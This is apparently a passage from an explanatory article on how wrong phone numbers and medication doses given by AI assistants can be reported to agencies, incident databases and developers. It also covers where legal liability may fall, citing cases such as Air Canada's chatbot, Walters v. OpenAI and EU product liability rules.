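Someone who has lost money to a false support line can complain to the FBI or the FTC, and someone harmed by a wrong dose can report a medication error to the FDA's MedWatch programme. These agencies focus mainly on the fraud or the medicine, so a complaint may not mention the assistant. A question on the form about where the victim found the number or dose would help identify these cases, especially if it listed AI answers separately from search results.

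Public collections of AI incidents, such as the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor, draw heavily on news reports. A newspaper reported Fernando's misdirected calls, but most people in his position probably just block the callers. These collections can reveal new kinds of error but can't be used to calculate an error rate, since nobody knows how many correct answers there were for each reported failure.

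The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, which include deaths and serious harm to health. A fatal dosing error might qualify, but a traveller's loss of a few thousand dollars probably wouldn't, though one planted phone number could cause thousands of such losses.

A channel for reporting errors to the developer would be most useful, because only the developer can stop the answer. A reported phone number is quick to check against the company's contact page. If the two don't match, the developer can block the number the same day and investigate its source later. The same procedure would help Fernando.

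### Legal responsibility

A company is most clearly responsible when its assistant misinforms its own customers. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same reasoning would fit a bank whose chatbot gave the wrong number for the bank's fraud line, but it fits less well when a general assistant gives the wrong number.

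Courts ruled differently in 2025 on false statements by general assistants about people or organisations. In May, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The journalist hadn't believed it, and OpenAI had warned users about errors. In September, a court in Hamburg issued an injunction against xAI over a false statement by its chatbot Grok about the campaign group Campact's funding.

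The Georgia case also depended partly on negligence, and the court found no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Published sourcing rules and audits could supply such evidence in a later case. If several developers checked bank numbers against the banks' own pages and made few errors, a developer that didn't check would find it harder to argue that a wrong number was unavoidable. This could also discourage companies from publishing their rules, since breaking one may count against them.

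Regulators can also use consumer protection law against companies that exaggerate how accurate their products are. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the tool was only 53% accurate on general text in independent testing, and its order barred Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence. A developer that labels phone numbers "verified" makes a similar claim that an audit can test.

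In the United States, Section 230 generally protects online services from liability for what other people post, but how far it covers text written by a model is disputed. The protection seems to fit a false number copied from a scammer's page better than one the model invented. Developers might then face more legal risk for accidental errors than for repeating a fraud.

Product liability law may matter most for doses, because it can make a manufacturer pay for injuries without proof of carelessness. But courts have usually refused to treat information as a product. In 1991, a US appeals court ruled against two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide. In 2021, the EU's highest court ruled against a reader injured by following a newspaper's health tip, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes.

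The mushroom ruling left a possible exception for technical tools. Earlier American courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, and the judges explained that a chart is a technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. A dose or phone number that someone uses exactly as given seems closer to a chart than to a book. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI, but only for defects in the app and not for the ideas it expressed. A lawyer could argue that a missing dose check is also an app defect.

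Europe's new product liability rules expressly cover software, though according to their preamble information is still not a product. The rules apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They allow claims for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses. A patient with liver damage might therefore have a claim, while a traveller who paid a fake airline would have to rely on other law.
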